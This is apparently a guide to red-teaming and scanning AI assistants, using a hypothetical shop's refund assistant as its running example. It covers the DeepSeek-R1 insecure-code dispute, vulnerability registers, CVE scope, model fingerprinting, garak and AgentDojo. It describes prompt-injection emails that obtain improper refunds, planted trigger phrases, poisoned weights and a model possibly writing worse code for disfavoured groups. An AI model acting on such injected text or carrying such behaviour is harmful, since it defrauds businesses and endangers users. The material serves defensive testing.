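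The forum experiment doesn't refute CrowdStrike's result. With only 100 answers per condition, it would probably have missed a gap of 8 points. About 85% of its answers counted as vulnerable even without a trigger, compared with 19% of CrowdStrike's, so the tasks or the scoring must have been very different. gersonkroiz acknowledges that the team had no security background and that CrowdStrike's post left out many experimental details.

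### Explaining the DeepSeek-R1 result

If the effect is real, sabotage is one explanation. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from US government devices, told Politico that the research showed the Chinese Communist Party would use any available tool to undermine national security. VentureBeat described DeepSeek as weaponising its compliance with Chinese regulation. CrowdStrike itself thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code.

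CrowdStrike suggests instead that the insecure code may be an unintended side effect of deliberate political training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to meet them. The model could then have learned to associate Falun Gong or the Uyghurs with bad things in general, and written worse code when prompts mentioned them. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject unexpectedly makes a model behave badly elsewhere.

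A more mundane possibility is that any extra context changes the code a model writes. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) tested this in *SecDrift* with nine coding tasks set in eight industries, including healthcare and nuclear monitoring. Static analysis flagged 14.0% of the answers to neutral prompts and 11.4% of the answers to industry prompts. The difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when they left out two types of weakness. This suggests that naming an industry does not by itself make code less secure. But the study did not include politically sensitive groups, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote code for only 43% of its prompts. The analysis tools also missed flaws, since the researchers hand-checked 90 programs in categories where the tools had flagged nothing and found 24 vulnerable.

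Refusals could also distort the comparison. If R1 refuses the easier tasks more often when a prompt mentions Falun Gong, the remaining answers will look less secure on average even though no individual answer got worse. CrowdStrike does not explain how it counted refusals.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Training data that pairs the named groups with insecure code; the same exploitable flaw in many answers | Equally poor work on tasks where a flaw would be no use to an attacker |
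| Side effect of political training | Code security gets worse only after that training; another model given similar training, without any insecure code, shows the same effect | The effect is already present before the political training |
| Ordinary sensitivity to context | Neutral place names and groups have the same effect | Only politically sensitive names have an effect |
| Measurement error or refusals | The gap disappears when the judge can't see the names, or when testers compare only tasks that R1 answered under both prompts | The gap remains when testers attack the running programs |

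Outsiders could collect much of this evidence, since the weights are public. But they would need DeepSeek's cooperation to examine the training data, or to compare the model before and after any political training.

CrowdStrike's published examples are mixed evidence on whether the flaws were planted. In one, the code for a Tibetan financial institution was not valid PHP, the language the task required. That looks more like careless work than a planted vulnerability, since a saboteur would want the program to run. In another, R1 built a working website for a Uyghur community but left its administration page open to anyone. The forum team found no decline in R1's general coding ability when it added the triggers, which is weak evidence against careless work.

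Results for the Islamic State would be informative because it has little support in any country. If code for it is as bad as code for Falun Gong, a general association with disliked groups becomes a more plausible explanation. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an AI-generated summary of earlier coverage, lists the Islamic State among the affected groups and mentions nearly twice as many flaws for some of them, but CrowdStrike's November post gives no separate figure for it.

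It is still unclear whether the effect exists. If it does, it seems more likely to be a side effect than sabotage. Nobody has produced evidence of training on insecure code, and a saboteur who wanted Falun Gong to run vulnerable software would have little reason to make the model refuse almost half of the group's requests. A side effect would belong in the grid under emergent behaviour that causes harm in ordinary use, because the programmers who receive the bad code haven't attacked the model, although someone would still have to attack the resulting software before a breach occurred. The refusals may have a different origin from the insecure code, since refusing to help a banned group is closer to a plausible aim of political training.

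### What the origin changes for a tester

The answer to who put a behaviour there affects where a tester should look and who can repair it.

| Who put it there | Example at the shop | Where to look | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The assistant agrees with customers who are wrong about the returns policy | A wide range of ordinary conversations, plus hostile inputs if harm requires an attacker | The provider can retrain the model; the shop can add checks around it |
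| The provider | The model favours products from the provider's business partners | The provider's documentation, and other models' answers to the same questions | The provider; the shop can counteract it or change models |
| The shop | The system prompt tells the assistant to promote the shop's own brand | The system prompt, and the record of who changed it | The shop |
| Someone who tampered | A certain phrase gets any refund approved | The source of the model files and training data, and the logs of who had access | Whoever controls the affected component, usually by replacing it with a clean copy |

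The shop has only black-box access to the model, so it may have to rely on others for some of this information. An outside tester may have even less access and be unable to tell whether a behavior comes from the shop's instructions or the provider's training.

Origin also affects who is accountable. If someone in marketing wrote the instruction to promote the shop's brand, the main question is who approved it. If the behaviour is emergent, people are more likely to argue about who should have found it, so it matters what the provider and the shop tested and what they already knew. Regulators have also shown an interest in causes. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI described a need to report the chain of events leading to an incident and to analyse its root causes.

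### Whether a tester needs to know the origin

A tester could reasonably object that the origin of a fault is often unknowable from outside and that only behaviour matters. This is correct for much of a scan. A detector that checks whether the assistant called the refund function works the same way whether the fault is emergent or planted, and a limit on refunds protects the shop in both cases. Despite the DeepSeek-R1 dispute, CrowdStrike advised companies to test a coding assistant in the environment where they plan to use it, which is sensible whichever explanation is right.

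A tester sees a model's behaviour only on the inputs they try, so how strongly a clean result counts as evidence of safety depends partly on where they think a threat might come from. Suppose a fault appears at random in 1% of ordinary conversations. A scan of 300 such conversations has only about a 5% chance of missing it. But if someone has planted a behaviour that appears only with a particular phrase, the scan will miss it unless one of the conversations contains that phrase. Running another 300 ordinary conversations probably won't help, but checking where the model files came from might. Emergent behaviour can also be hard to trigger, so this is a difference of degree.

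Origin also matters after a repair. Even if the assistant stops responding to one planted phrase, whoever planted it may have planted others, so the shop should stop trusting anything that person had access to. If a badly worded instruction caused the problem, the shop has no such reason for suspicion.

The shop can limit refunds immediately, before it knows the origin. It can record the origin as unknown, along with any evidence it has, because a guess recorded as fact could lead the next tester to look in the wrong place. If someone later finds the cause in the system prompt's change history, the shop can update the record.

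## Keeping a register of known vulnerabilities

A scan can only find faults that are on its list. Suppose the shop writes its probes in March, and in April a researcher publishes a new way to hide instructions in an email. A scan with those probes in May won't test for the new trick, so the assistant could pass and still be vulnerable to it. 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for paying outsiders who report faults in AI models, argues that most scanners ship with a static set of probes built from academic papers and published vulnerabilities. 0DIN offers a competing scanner, so it has a reason to stress this weakness, but any list goes out of date if nobody maintains it.

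A team that tests regularly therefore needs a register of known vulnerabilities, with enough detail on each for a tester to write a probe and judge the result.

### What an entry must contain

An entry should let someone else repeat the test and get a similar result. It needs the affected model and version, the settings (such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token) and the conditions under which the fault appears, including the system prompt, tools and filters. It also needs a reproducible test, a rule for what counts as success, and the number of successes and attempts, along with the severity, the date of the latest test and the repair status.

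In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI faults or incidents. Developers told them that a useful report gives the model, the version, the location and the access channel (the developer's website, its API or another company's product). Most of the systems either collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

The success rate matters because a model's outputs vary between runs. Without it, "the email obtained a refund" could mean once in two attempts or once in two hundred.

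### Identifying the model under test

The tester should confirm which model is answering before recording anything about it. If the provider has swapped the model, the tester may record a fault against a model that doesn't have it, or conclude that a repair worked when the fault disappeared only because the model changed. Asking the assistant which model it is isn't reliable, because the system prompt may have given it another name.

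*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues of 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models. Outputs from 11 of them were statistically incompatible with the developer's reference weights. A provider can save money by substituting a cheaper model or storing the weights at lower precision.

Fingerprinting can detect some of these substitutions. *AdaptPrint* (2026) defines a model's fingerprint as a signature that distinguishes it from other models. Unlike a watermark, which a developer adds on purpose, a fingerprint usually comes from characteristics the model already has. Fingerprinting is active, as *Say Shibboleth* (2026) uses the term, when the tester chooses the queries, and passive when the tester only observes outputs. LLMmap, an active method, sends eight specially written probes and uses a trained classifier to identify the model version from the answers.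 According to Bruckner, it covers 42 versions.

Bruckner's own method relies on the fact that language models are bad at being random. It asks for a random number, colour, animal or city, a coin flip and similar one-word answers, with ten tasks in each of four languages. Repeating each question, usually 30 times, gives a distribution of answers. The tester first collects these distributions from a deployment they trust, such as the developer's own API, then compares them with answers from the endpoint in question. The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

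JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the fractions of the time that the two endpoints give answer i. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the endpoints have no answers in common. If one endpoint answers "heads" 90% of the time and the other 60%, the divergence for that question is about 0.09. The tester averages the divergences over all the questions and accepts the claimed identity if the average is below a threshold.

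Across 165 models, the method had an equal error rate of 7.3%, measured at the threshold where it rejects true matches as often as it accepts false ones. The rate was 10.6% when the method used only eight of the 40 combinations of task and language, or about 120 short queries. Matching each model to its nearest neighbour identified the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance, so the method gives only weak evidence of an unknown model's ancestry.

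At a 7.3% error rate, a daily check would give a false alarm about once a fortnight. After a mismatch, the shop should therefore repeat the test and question the provider rather than accuse anyone. The real error rate may be higher, because Bruckner tested genuine matches by comparing two halves of one model's answers from the same collection period. Of 34 pairs in which two providers served nominally the same model, 10 differed enough to look like different models. Some providers may have changed the model, or the fingerprint may be picking up harmless differences in how they run it. Bruckner also left out models whose hidden reasoning users can't switch off.

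A dishonest provider could try to recognise test queries and send only those to the genuine model. Bruckner argues that distinctive prompts like LLMmap's are easier to recognise than everyday questions that a tester can reword.

Other methods identify the base model from which a model was derived. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes prompts that force a consistent preference between pairs of tokens, which persists through further training. In tests on five base models and around 700 suspect models, the method detected most derived models with almost no false positives. If the shop learned that its rented model was a customised version of a public one, it could start with the public model's known faults.

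None of these methods identifies the shop's tools or filters, so the shop has to look those up in its own change log. It should fingerprint the model through the API so that the shop's system prompt doesn't affect the answers.

### How far the CVE system covers models

CVE is the obvious place to look for existing entries. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the identifiers, each within a declared scope. Dumbris (2026) reports in *CSAI Is Now Issuing CVEs for MCP Servers* that there are several hundred of these authorities, and that in April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance's CSAI Foundation became the first with a scope specifically for AI infrastructure. Its scope includes MCP servers, which are programs that connect models to tools.

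Few CVE records concern attacks on models. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of language-model agents to classify about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. The system labelled roughly 2,000 of them (1.57%) as relevant to AI. Two-thirds of those were conventional faults in AI software, and the other 670 or so (about 0.52% of all the records) concerned attacks on AI itself.

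Part of the reason is that the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. An invented returns policy doesn't qualify if nobody exploits it. The rules forbid numbering authorities from refusing an identifier solely because a product uses AI. But they advise against treating the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, and a numbering authority could read this as excluding many jailbreaks.

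OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE identifiers for its own products, but its policy excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations and directs people to report them through other channels. It also generally assigns no identifier for faults on its own servers. A serious fault in a rented model could therefore be fixed, or left unfixed, without the customer ever seeing a CVE record for it.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends this kind of boundary. It proposes asking whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that breached security, and whether an identifier would help users fix that particular model. For most attacks, NVIDIA answers no to both, because every model is susceptible to them and the fix belongs in the application. It makes a possible exception for weights deliberately poisoned with a backdoor, since users can identify and replace those files.

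NVIDIA is right that recording only that a model is susceptible to jailbreaks would help nobody. But a record of a reproducible jailbreak that works on one version and fails on the next would help a customer choose between them. This may justify keeping a separate register for model behaviour rather than extending CVE to cover it.

The CVE Program has found the boundary hard to draw. A survey on AI-related assignments had "surprisingly mixed results", according to meeting notes from January 2025 (CVE Program, 2025). By October, the program's AI working group had drafted guidance and told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications, not in models (CVE Board, 2025).

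Prompt injection faults in applications do receive identifiers. GCVE's *CWE 1427* page lists one in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page lists another in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, where a crafted prompt could bypass the step at which a person approves code before it runs. Both records list the affected versions, and users could install a fixed version. The shop's refund fault is less likely to get a CVE record because only the shop runs that application, so no one else needs to act.

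### Registers specific to AI

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), from the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, accepts reports of faults in any AI system, whether or not they have caused harm. The AI Incident Database mainly records events that have happened. Its *List of taxonomies* includes classifications by harm, by technical failure and by the Repository's categories. A tester can learn from the database that assistants have misled customers, but still has to work out an input that would reproduce the problem.

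| Register | What it accepts, as Longpre and colleagues classify it | Required fields | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates disclosure among companies | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | A fault that affects several companies |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | Finding faults that CVE excludes |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | 7 | Deciding which harms to test for |
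| 0DIN | Vulnerabilities and hazards, plus incidents already reported elsewhere | 9 | New probes |

0DIN has the most direct route from a report to a test. Researchers submit findings, and 0DIN's staff review them, assign each to a category of jailbreak, and turn suitable ones into probes. In March 2026, 0DIN released its scanner, which is built on garak, as open source. It also announced the release of 19 findings from its disclosure pipeline that month, but the announcement doesn't include a total for reports or payments. Users of its hosted service get some probes before public disclosure, so a team using only the free version may have to wait longer to test for a new attack.

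### Reporting a fault to the people who can fix it

A private register helps only its owner. If the false email works because of how the model treats quoted messages, other shops that rent the same model may be vulnerable too. Reporting the vulnerability to the vendor can be difficult. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure channel.

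Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know about existing channels for reporting flaws. Those who knew of them often had to fill in several overlapping forms, which ranged from 7 fields to 53. Only three of the 12 reporting systems allowed anonymous reports. Eight coordinated with other organisations, but there was little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors whose models might share the flaw.

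FLARE-AI is their attempt to fix this. It builds on a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for stronger disclosure of flaws that outsiders find in general-purpose AI. Both define "flaw" broadly enough to cover safety as well as security, so an invented returns policy would count. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form then shows only the relevant questions, six of which are compulsory. It produces a report that software can read, which the reporter can download or send to several developers, databases and security agencies at once.

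The researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and several of the organisations that will receive reports have committed to connecting to FLARE-AI. Security researchers tried early prototypes by reporting real flaws they had already found, which helped improve the form. A public demonstration is available, but nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

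Standard forms also don't protect a tester whom a company threatens to sue or ban. Longpre and colleagues say safe harbour (a promise not to punish good-faith research) is essential, but they acknowledge that a reporting system can't settle questions of liability. Even a company that invites reports may not have authorised every kind of test. The shop should get written permission from its provider before running attacks against the rented model, and should offer similar terms to anyone who tests its assistant.

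### When two prompts are the same vulnerability

The shop could write a thousand versions of the false email, and listing each as a separate vulnerability would make the register useless for counting. But a single entry for all prompt injections would hide which entry points remain open.

Under CVE's rules, two faults get separate identifiers if they are "independently fixable", and share one if the numbering authority is uncertain. The test works well for code, where a patch changes particular lines. With a language model, the answer depends on the repair someone has in mind. Suppose two differently worded prompts each get a model to issue an improper refund. A filter could block one wording but not the other, which would make them separate faults. A check inside the refund function would stop both, along with improper refunds caused by false delivery notes in an order record, so all three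 would count as one fault.

Under the rule about imperfect detection, if an attacker rewords the email to get past a phrase filter, the shop should treat the new wording as another example of the same fault, because the filter never repaired it. The shop could keep one entry for each combination of entry point and harmful action. All the emails that obtain refunds would share an entry, with the wordings listed as variants. False delivery notes would get their own entry, since the shop could stop the assistant from reading them while still letting it read the inbox. A link between the two entries would show that one check on refunds addresses both.

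A fault that affects several models also raises the question of whether to create one entry or several. CVE requires a single identifier when products share the vulnerable code, and recommends separate ones when they don't or when nobody knows whether they do. Two companies' models may be vulnerable to the same jailbreak without sharing code, and outsiders can rarely see whether they share training data. Separate entries under a common label are safer, because one company may fix its model while the other does not.

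### Severity when success is a matter of chance

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. The GitLab fault scored 6.4, or medium. Its record lists a high impact on confidentiality and integrity, no impact on availability, and high attack complexity. CVSS has no field for how often an attack succeeds, so an email that works once in twenty attempts could receive the same score as one that works nineteen times.

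OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to add what is missing for agents. According to *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, a summary of the March 2026 draft, it adds factors such as how independently the agent acts and which tools it can use to CVSS 4.0, and it also gives a score from 0 to 10. For example, the shop's assistant should score higher with a refund tool than without one. OWASP intends the scores to help people decide whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it.

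*OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) lists non-determinism as another of the factors. But an agent's general unpredictability is different from the success rate of a particular attack, since a very unpredictable agent might still resist the false email almost every time.

A low success rate also offers little protection if an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each email succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 5% success rate and forty emails, this chance is about 87%, and the fraudster can expect two refunds. The shop might tolerate this if refunds are small. It should be less tolerant of a prompt that reveals a customer's address at the same rate, because a single success can do lasting harm.

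The register should therefore keep the success rate, the cost of an attempt and the damage from one success in separate fields, even if it also gives an overall score. A team can then recalculate the priority when something changes, such as a new limit on how many emails the assistant handles from one sender. Identifiers alone aren't enough to set priorities, as Ray Carney of the security company Tenable said of conventional software at a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July. Another speaker, Saeed Abbasi of Qualys, wanted CVE records to show how vulnerabilities can be chained together. The shop can do this by linking its entries for the inbox and the refund tool.

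### How much to publish

Testers need the original prompt to reproduce a fault, but publishing it would let fraudsters reproduce the fault too. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) therefore divides its material into two sets. The public set includes the method, sanitised prompts and scoring rules. Full transcripts, and the key showing which provider's model produced each result, go only to affected providers and, under confidentiality, to peer reviewers.

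If the register omits the prompt, a tester with only a general description may write a weaker version and wrongly conclude that their own system is safe. Giving other deployers of the same model restricted access to the prompt would help, though each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. A large central store is also an attractive target for attackers, and FLARE-AI avoids this risk by not keeping copies of reports by default.

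OpenAI asks reporters not to disclose a vulnerability until it has a fix or sufficient mitigation. That suits faults in ordinary code, but prompt injection may never have a complete fix, so reporters could wait indefinitely unless they and OpenAI agree on a disclosure date. Some material should never go into a register. Child sexual abuse material can be illegal even to keep as evidence, so FLARE-AI directs people to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting it.

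### A sample entry for the refund fault

The details and figures in this entry are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Email posing as an internal note obtains a refund outside the returns policy |
| Classification | Indirect prompt injection, then tool invocation (ATLAS AML.T0051.001 and AML.T0053); emergent |
| Model | The provider's dated version name, reached through its own API; fingerprint matched on the day of the test |
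| Application | System prompt version 31; inbox, order lookup and refund tools enabled; no filter on incoming email |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7; all other settings at the provider's defaults |
| Conditions | The order exists but is too old to return; the email comes from an outside address; no employee reviews the refund |
| Test | On a test copy with dummy payments, send a message that imitates the returns department and asks for a refund; 20 wordings, 10 attempts each |
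| Success rule | The payment log shows a refund, whatever the assistant's reply claims |
| Result | 10 refunds in 200 attempts (5%), including 6 from one wording |
| Severity | Medium: each success costs the shop up to the price of an order, but anyone can send unlimited emails |
| Dates | Found 3 September 2026; last tested 21 September 2026 |
| Repair status | Partly repaired: the refund function now rejects orders outside the policy; on retesting, the assistant requested 11 refunds and the function paid none |
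| Access | Exact wordings restricted to the shop and the provider; other fields available to anyone using the same model |
| Retest | After any change to the model, system prompt or tools, or if the fingerprint stops matching |

The 5% average understates the risk from a fraudster who finds the most effective wording, which worked in 6 of 10 attempts. The shop should test that wording again before relying on the 60% figure, because ten attempts is a small sample and the shop picked the wording after seeing the results.

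The repair is only partial because the assistant still treats the email's claims as true. If the shop later lets the assistant change delivery addresses and someone adapts the message to redirect a parcel, that attack would get a new entry linked to this one.

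## Writing probes and running a scan

The register entry for the refund fault lists 20 wordings of a false email and a rule for judging success. To test for the fault automatically, the shop needs a program that delivers each wording, collects the results and applies the rule. Garak, an open-source scanner (Derczynski et al., 2024), divides this work among generators, probes, detectors and buffs. Other scanners have similar parts under different names.

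### Garak's four parts

A generator connects garak to the target. According to garak's *Key Concepts and Classes*, it takes a prompt, returns the output, and handles logins and connections. It can be any Python function or API that produces text from an input, so the target doesn't have to be a bare language model. The shop could point garak at its provider's API or at the assistant's own chat address.

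A probe determines which prompts to send and how often, and can send thousands in a run. Some of garak's probes hide a request in an unusual encoding or in characters that don't appear on screen. Others test whether the model will repeat its training data. One family tests whether the model, when asked for code, recommends software packages that don't exist, because an attacker could register a malicious package under the invented name. Garak records each try as an "attempt".

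Garak's simplest detectors search the outputs for keywords, while others use classifiers trained to recognise features such as toxic language. The detector for invented packages looks up each package name in a public repository. By default, garak uses the detectors that each probe specifies. garak's *Managing it* describes another mode that applies every selected detector to every selected probe. The default produces fewer irrelevant results, but applying every detector could catch side effects, such as insults in the replies to an encoding probe.

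Buffs alter a probe's prompts before garak sends them. They can paraphrase, translate or encode a prompt, or change the model's settings. Derczynski and colleagues compare this to fuzzing, in which testers feed a program many distorted inputs to see what breaks it. A paraphrasing buff could turn the shop's 20 emails into 100. But each new version takes as much compute to run as the original, and a bad paraphrase may lose whatever made the attack work. The shop should read a sample of the paraphrases before trusting a low success rate.

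A component called the harness coordinates all this, and an evaluator converts the detectors' judgements into pass or fail results.

### One harmless test from prompt to report

garak's *Reading the results* goes through a test for profanity on GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI that anyone can download. The run dates from July 2023, and the basic procedure is still the same.

The tester names the model and a single probe. Garak loads GPT-2, opens a report file, sends the probe's prompts and collects 20 outputs. Several keyword detectors then search those outputs, each for a different category of offensive language. The result for offensive references to animals is "PASS", with all 20 outputs acceptable. The result for offensive references to mental disability is "FAIL", with 17 of 20 acceptable and a failure rate of 15%. The run takes about 12 seconds.

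Each line gives the result for one combination of probe and detector, so both lines describe the same 20 outputs. A single bad output is enough for a "FAIL", whether the probe produced 20 outputs or 840. A keyword can also appear in a harmless sentence, so someone should read the three flagged outputs.

According to garak's *Reporting*, the report file gives each attempt a status of 0 before garak sends it, 1 once the target has responded, and 2 after evaluation. A separate hit log contains only the attempts that succeeded. DefectDojo's *Garak (LLM vulnerability scanner)* explains how to import this log into DefectDojo, a program for tracking vulnerabilities. Each record includes the prompt, output, probe, detector and score, which is enough for a developer to start investigating. A scan that never reached the model would also produce an empty hit log, so an empty log is not evidence that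 the system is safe.

### Garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Promptfoo

This section covers garak in the most detail because its structure is easy to follow, but three other open-source tools overlap with it. Microsoft's *PyRIT* describes a toolkit built by the company's AI Red Team and outside contributors. The toolkit includes a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and a framework for writing new attacks, and it can test complete applications over the web, including by operating a browser. Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* covers a set of PyRIT encoding tests modelled on garak's.

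The company Giskard makes a testing library of the same name. In *Announcing Giskard OSS v3*, Messiaen and Berenstein (2026) presented a version rebuilt for agents. It was in beta at the time and has since had a stable release. Promptfoo runs tests from a configuration file that developers can keep alongside the application's code.

| Tool | Who maintains it | Version | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
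| garak | NVIDIA and outside contributors | 0.15.0 as of June 2026 | Running a large set of existing probes |
| PyRIT | Microsoft and outside contributors | 1.2.1 | Attacks that develop over a conversation |
| Giskard | Giskard | 3.0.1 | Writing tests from a description of the application |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI and outside contributors | Changes often, so record the one installed | Repeating tests whenever the code changes |

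OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy Promptfoo, then an independent company, and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed, and the deal had not yet closed. The project's page now describes Promptfoo as part of OpenAI and still open source under the permissive MIT licence. In June, OpenAI (2026) recommended Promptfoo to users of Evals, a testing product that OpenAI is closing.

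A shop that rents its model from OpenAI would therefore be testing it with OpenAI's software. That isn't evidence that the results are biased, and anyone can inspect the code. But the shop should keep its own probes and success rules in a form it can move to another tool. Moving them takes care, and OpenAI advises users who recreate a grader (its term for a detector) in Promptfoo to validate it before relying on it to judge whether a system has got worse.

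### Fixed prompts and prompts written during the run

A fixed probe sends the same prompts every time. If the assistant resists 190 of 200 emails in March and 150 in April, the shop knows that different emails didn't cause the drop. Fixed prompts also cost little to run, and a developer can replay the exact prompt that succeeded. But Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that a set plan can make testing brittle and covers only a small part of what people might type.

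An adaptive probe uses another model to write prompts in response to the target's replies. Garak's version, atkgen, answers the target's last reply using a GPT-2 model that Derczynski and colleagues trained on conversations in which people had got a chatbot to produce toxic text. In their 2024 tests, atkgen elicited toxic replies from all seven targets, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an open model from Meta.

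This shows that even a very small attacking model can find some failures, but it is weak evidence about which targets are safer. GPT-4's rate was 2.9%, nearly three times that of GPT-3.5. The paper reports ten conversations per target in one place and twenty in another, with five replies each, so each rate comes from at most about 100 replies, and a gap of two replies could easily be chance. An adaptive probe also sends each target different prompts, which makes the rates harder to compare.

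A compromise is to have a model write the prompts before the run. Giskard's *Evals, Red Teaming and Test Generation for Agentic Systems* describes a scanner that generates a set of tests from a plain description of the target. If the shop saves those tests, it can repeat them in later runs. It could also use adaptive probes each month to look for new weaknesses, and add any prompt that succeeds to its fixed set.

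### One turn and many

A single-turn probe sends one message and checks the reply. This suits the false email, since the fraudster writes once and waits, but not a customer who keeps arguing. An assistant may state the returns deadline correctly twice and then give in on the fifth complaint, which only a multi-turn probe would reach.

Longer conversations cost more than their length suggests, because the application usually sends the model the whole conversation again at each turn. If each exchange adds about *t* tokens, the model reads roughly

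*t* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

tokens over *n* turns. With 300 tokens per exchange, a ten-turn conversation requires about 16,500 tokens of reading, compared with 3,000 for ten separate messages. Some providers charge less for text the model has recently read, which reduces the difference.

Multi-turn results are also harder to reproduce. Any variation in an early reply changes what follows, so a developer who replays the customer's side may not get the same ending. The tester should save complete conversations and check every turn. If the assistant reveals an address in its third reply and apologises in its fifth, a detector that checks only the last message will miss the leak. Giskard's commercial product added checks on any turn in September 2026, according to its *Release Notes*; earlier versions checked only the last turn.

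### Generic tests and tests fitted to the application

Generic probes come ready to use and cover failures that matter in most products, such as toxic language. However, they aren't based on the shop's returns policy, so they cannot tell an improper refund from a proper one. Derczynski and colleagues go further and argue that a model with no policy has no failure mode. In their view, harmful text from an unrestricted model may be undesirable, but it isn't a security fault.

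Tests fitted to an application start from what it should and shouldn't do. The sample description in Giskard's instructions is a customer support chatbot for an e-commerce platform, which is close to the shop's assistant. The scanner could use a description like that to generate sensible questions about deliveries and returns. But the description doesn't mention that the assistant reads email from strangers, so the shop should add the assistant's tools and the refund rules. It should still write the most important probes by hand.

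Fitted tests also need a baseline. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a feature, still experimental in July 2026, that separates an attack's technique, such as role-play, from its intent, such as getting the model to produce hate speech. A tester can first check whether the model shows a behaviour without any technique, then try one technique on many behaviours or many techniques on one behaviour.

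The shop can apply the same idea without the feature. Before concluding that the false email deceives the assistant, it should send honest refund requests for the same ineligible orders. If 5 of 100 false emails obtain a refund and 4 of 100 honest requests do too, the deception adds little, and the main fault is probably in how the assistant applies the returns policy. If no honest request succeeds, the false email is a much more likely cause.

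### Scanning the model and scanning the application

Many scans test a model through its provider's API, which is easy to set up. But the shop's customers never use that model by itself, and each part the shop adds can make an attack easier or harder.

| Target | What a scan can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The rented model alone | Weaknesses that any business renting it may share | Everything the shop added |
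| The model with the shop's system prompt | Whether the model keeps to its instructions in conversation | Filters, retrieved documents and tools |
| A test copy of the whole application | Whether an attack gets through and causes an action | Which part stopped a failed attack, unless the logs show it |

A good result on the bare model doesn't guarantee a good result on the application. The bare model can't pay a refund or open a stranger's email, so attacks that use those actions only become possible once the shop connects the tools. Derczynski and colleagues state that garak doesn't deal with faults in the wider system, such as insufficient access controls. An attack that works on the bare model may also fail on the application if a filter or a check in the refund function stops it.

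Testing a model both with and without its guardrails gives the most information. Red Hat's *Chapter 5. Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes an assessment that can target either a bare model or a model combined with guardrails. Suppose an attack succeeds 30% of the time on the shop's model alone and 2% with the filter on. The filter is clearly useful, but an attacker who finds wording it doesn't detect may still succeed 30% of the time.

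The probe also has to arrive through the same channel an attacker would use. If the tester pastes the false email into the chat window, the assistant receives it as a customer's message and may treat it differently from an email in the inbox. Since a garak generator can be any Python function, the shop could write one that places the email in a test inbox, waits for the assistant to process it, and returns the payment log along with the reply.

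### Test environments for agents

Agents should be tested without access to real payments or customer records. AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, is a set of simulated environments for testing prompt injection. The agent works with dummy data in an office workspace, a messaging service, a bank or a travel agency. The original release had 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases.

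Each security case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. In the simulated bank, for instance, the user may ask the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker's goal may be a transfer to another account. The environment inserts the attacker's text into material that the agent will read during the task. When the agent has finished, ordinary code checks the bank's final state to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether it made the transfer.

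This avoids relying on the agent's own account of what it did. It also matters whether the agent completes the user's task, because an agent that refuses to do anything would have a perfect security score. AgentDojo therefore reports how often the agent completes the user's tasks when there is no attack, how often it completes them during an attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal.

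AgentDojo can help the shop choose between models, but it doesn't contain the shop's tools or returns policy. Its tasks have also been public for two years, so newer models may have been trained on them. The shop needs its own test copy, with invented customers, a payment service that moves no money and an email account that can't send external mail. Each invented customer should have an address that appears nowhere else. If that address turns up in another customer's chat, the detector can flag a leak with near certainty.

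The tester should restore the test copy to the same starting state before every attempt. Otherwise, if the first attempt produces a refund, the assistant may reject the second because the order is already refunded, and the scan would record that rejection as successful resistance.

### A scan plan for the shop

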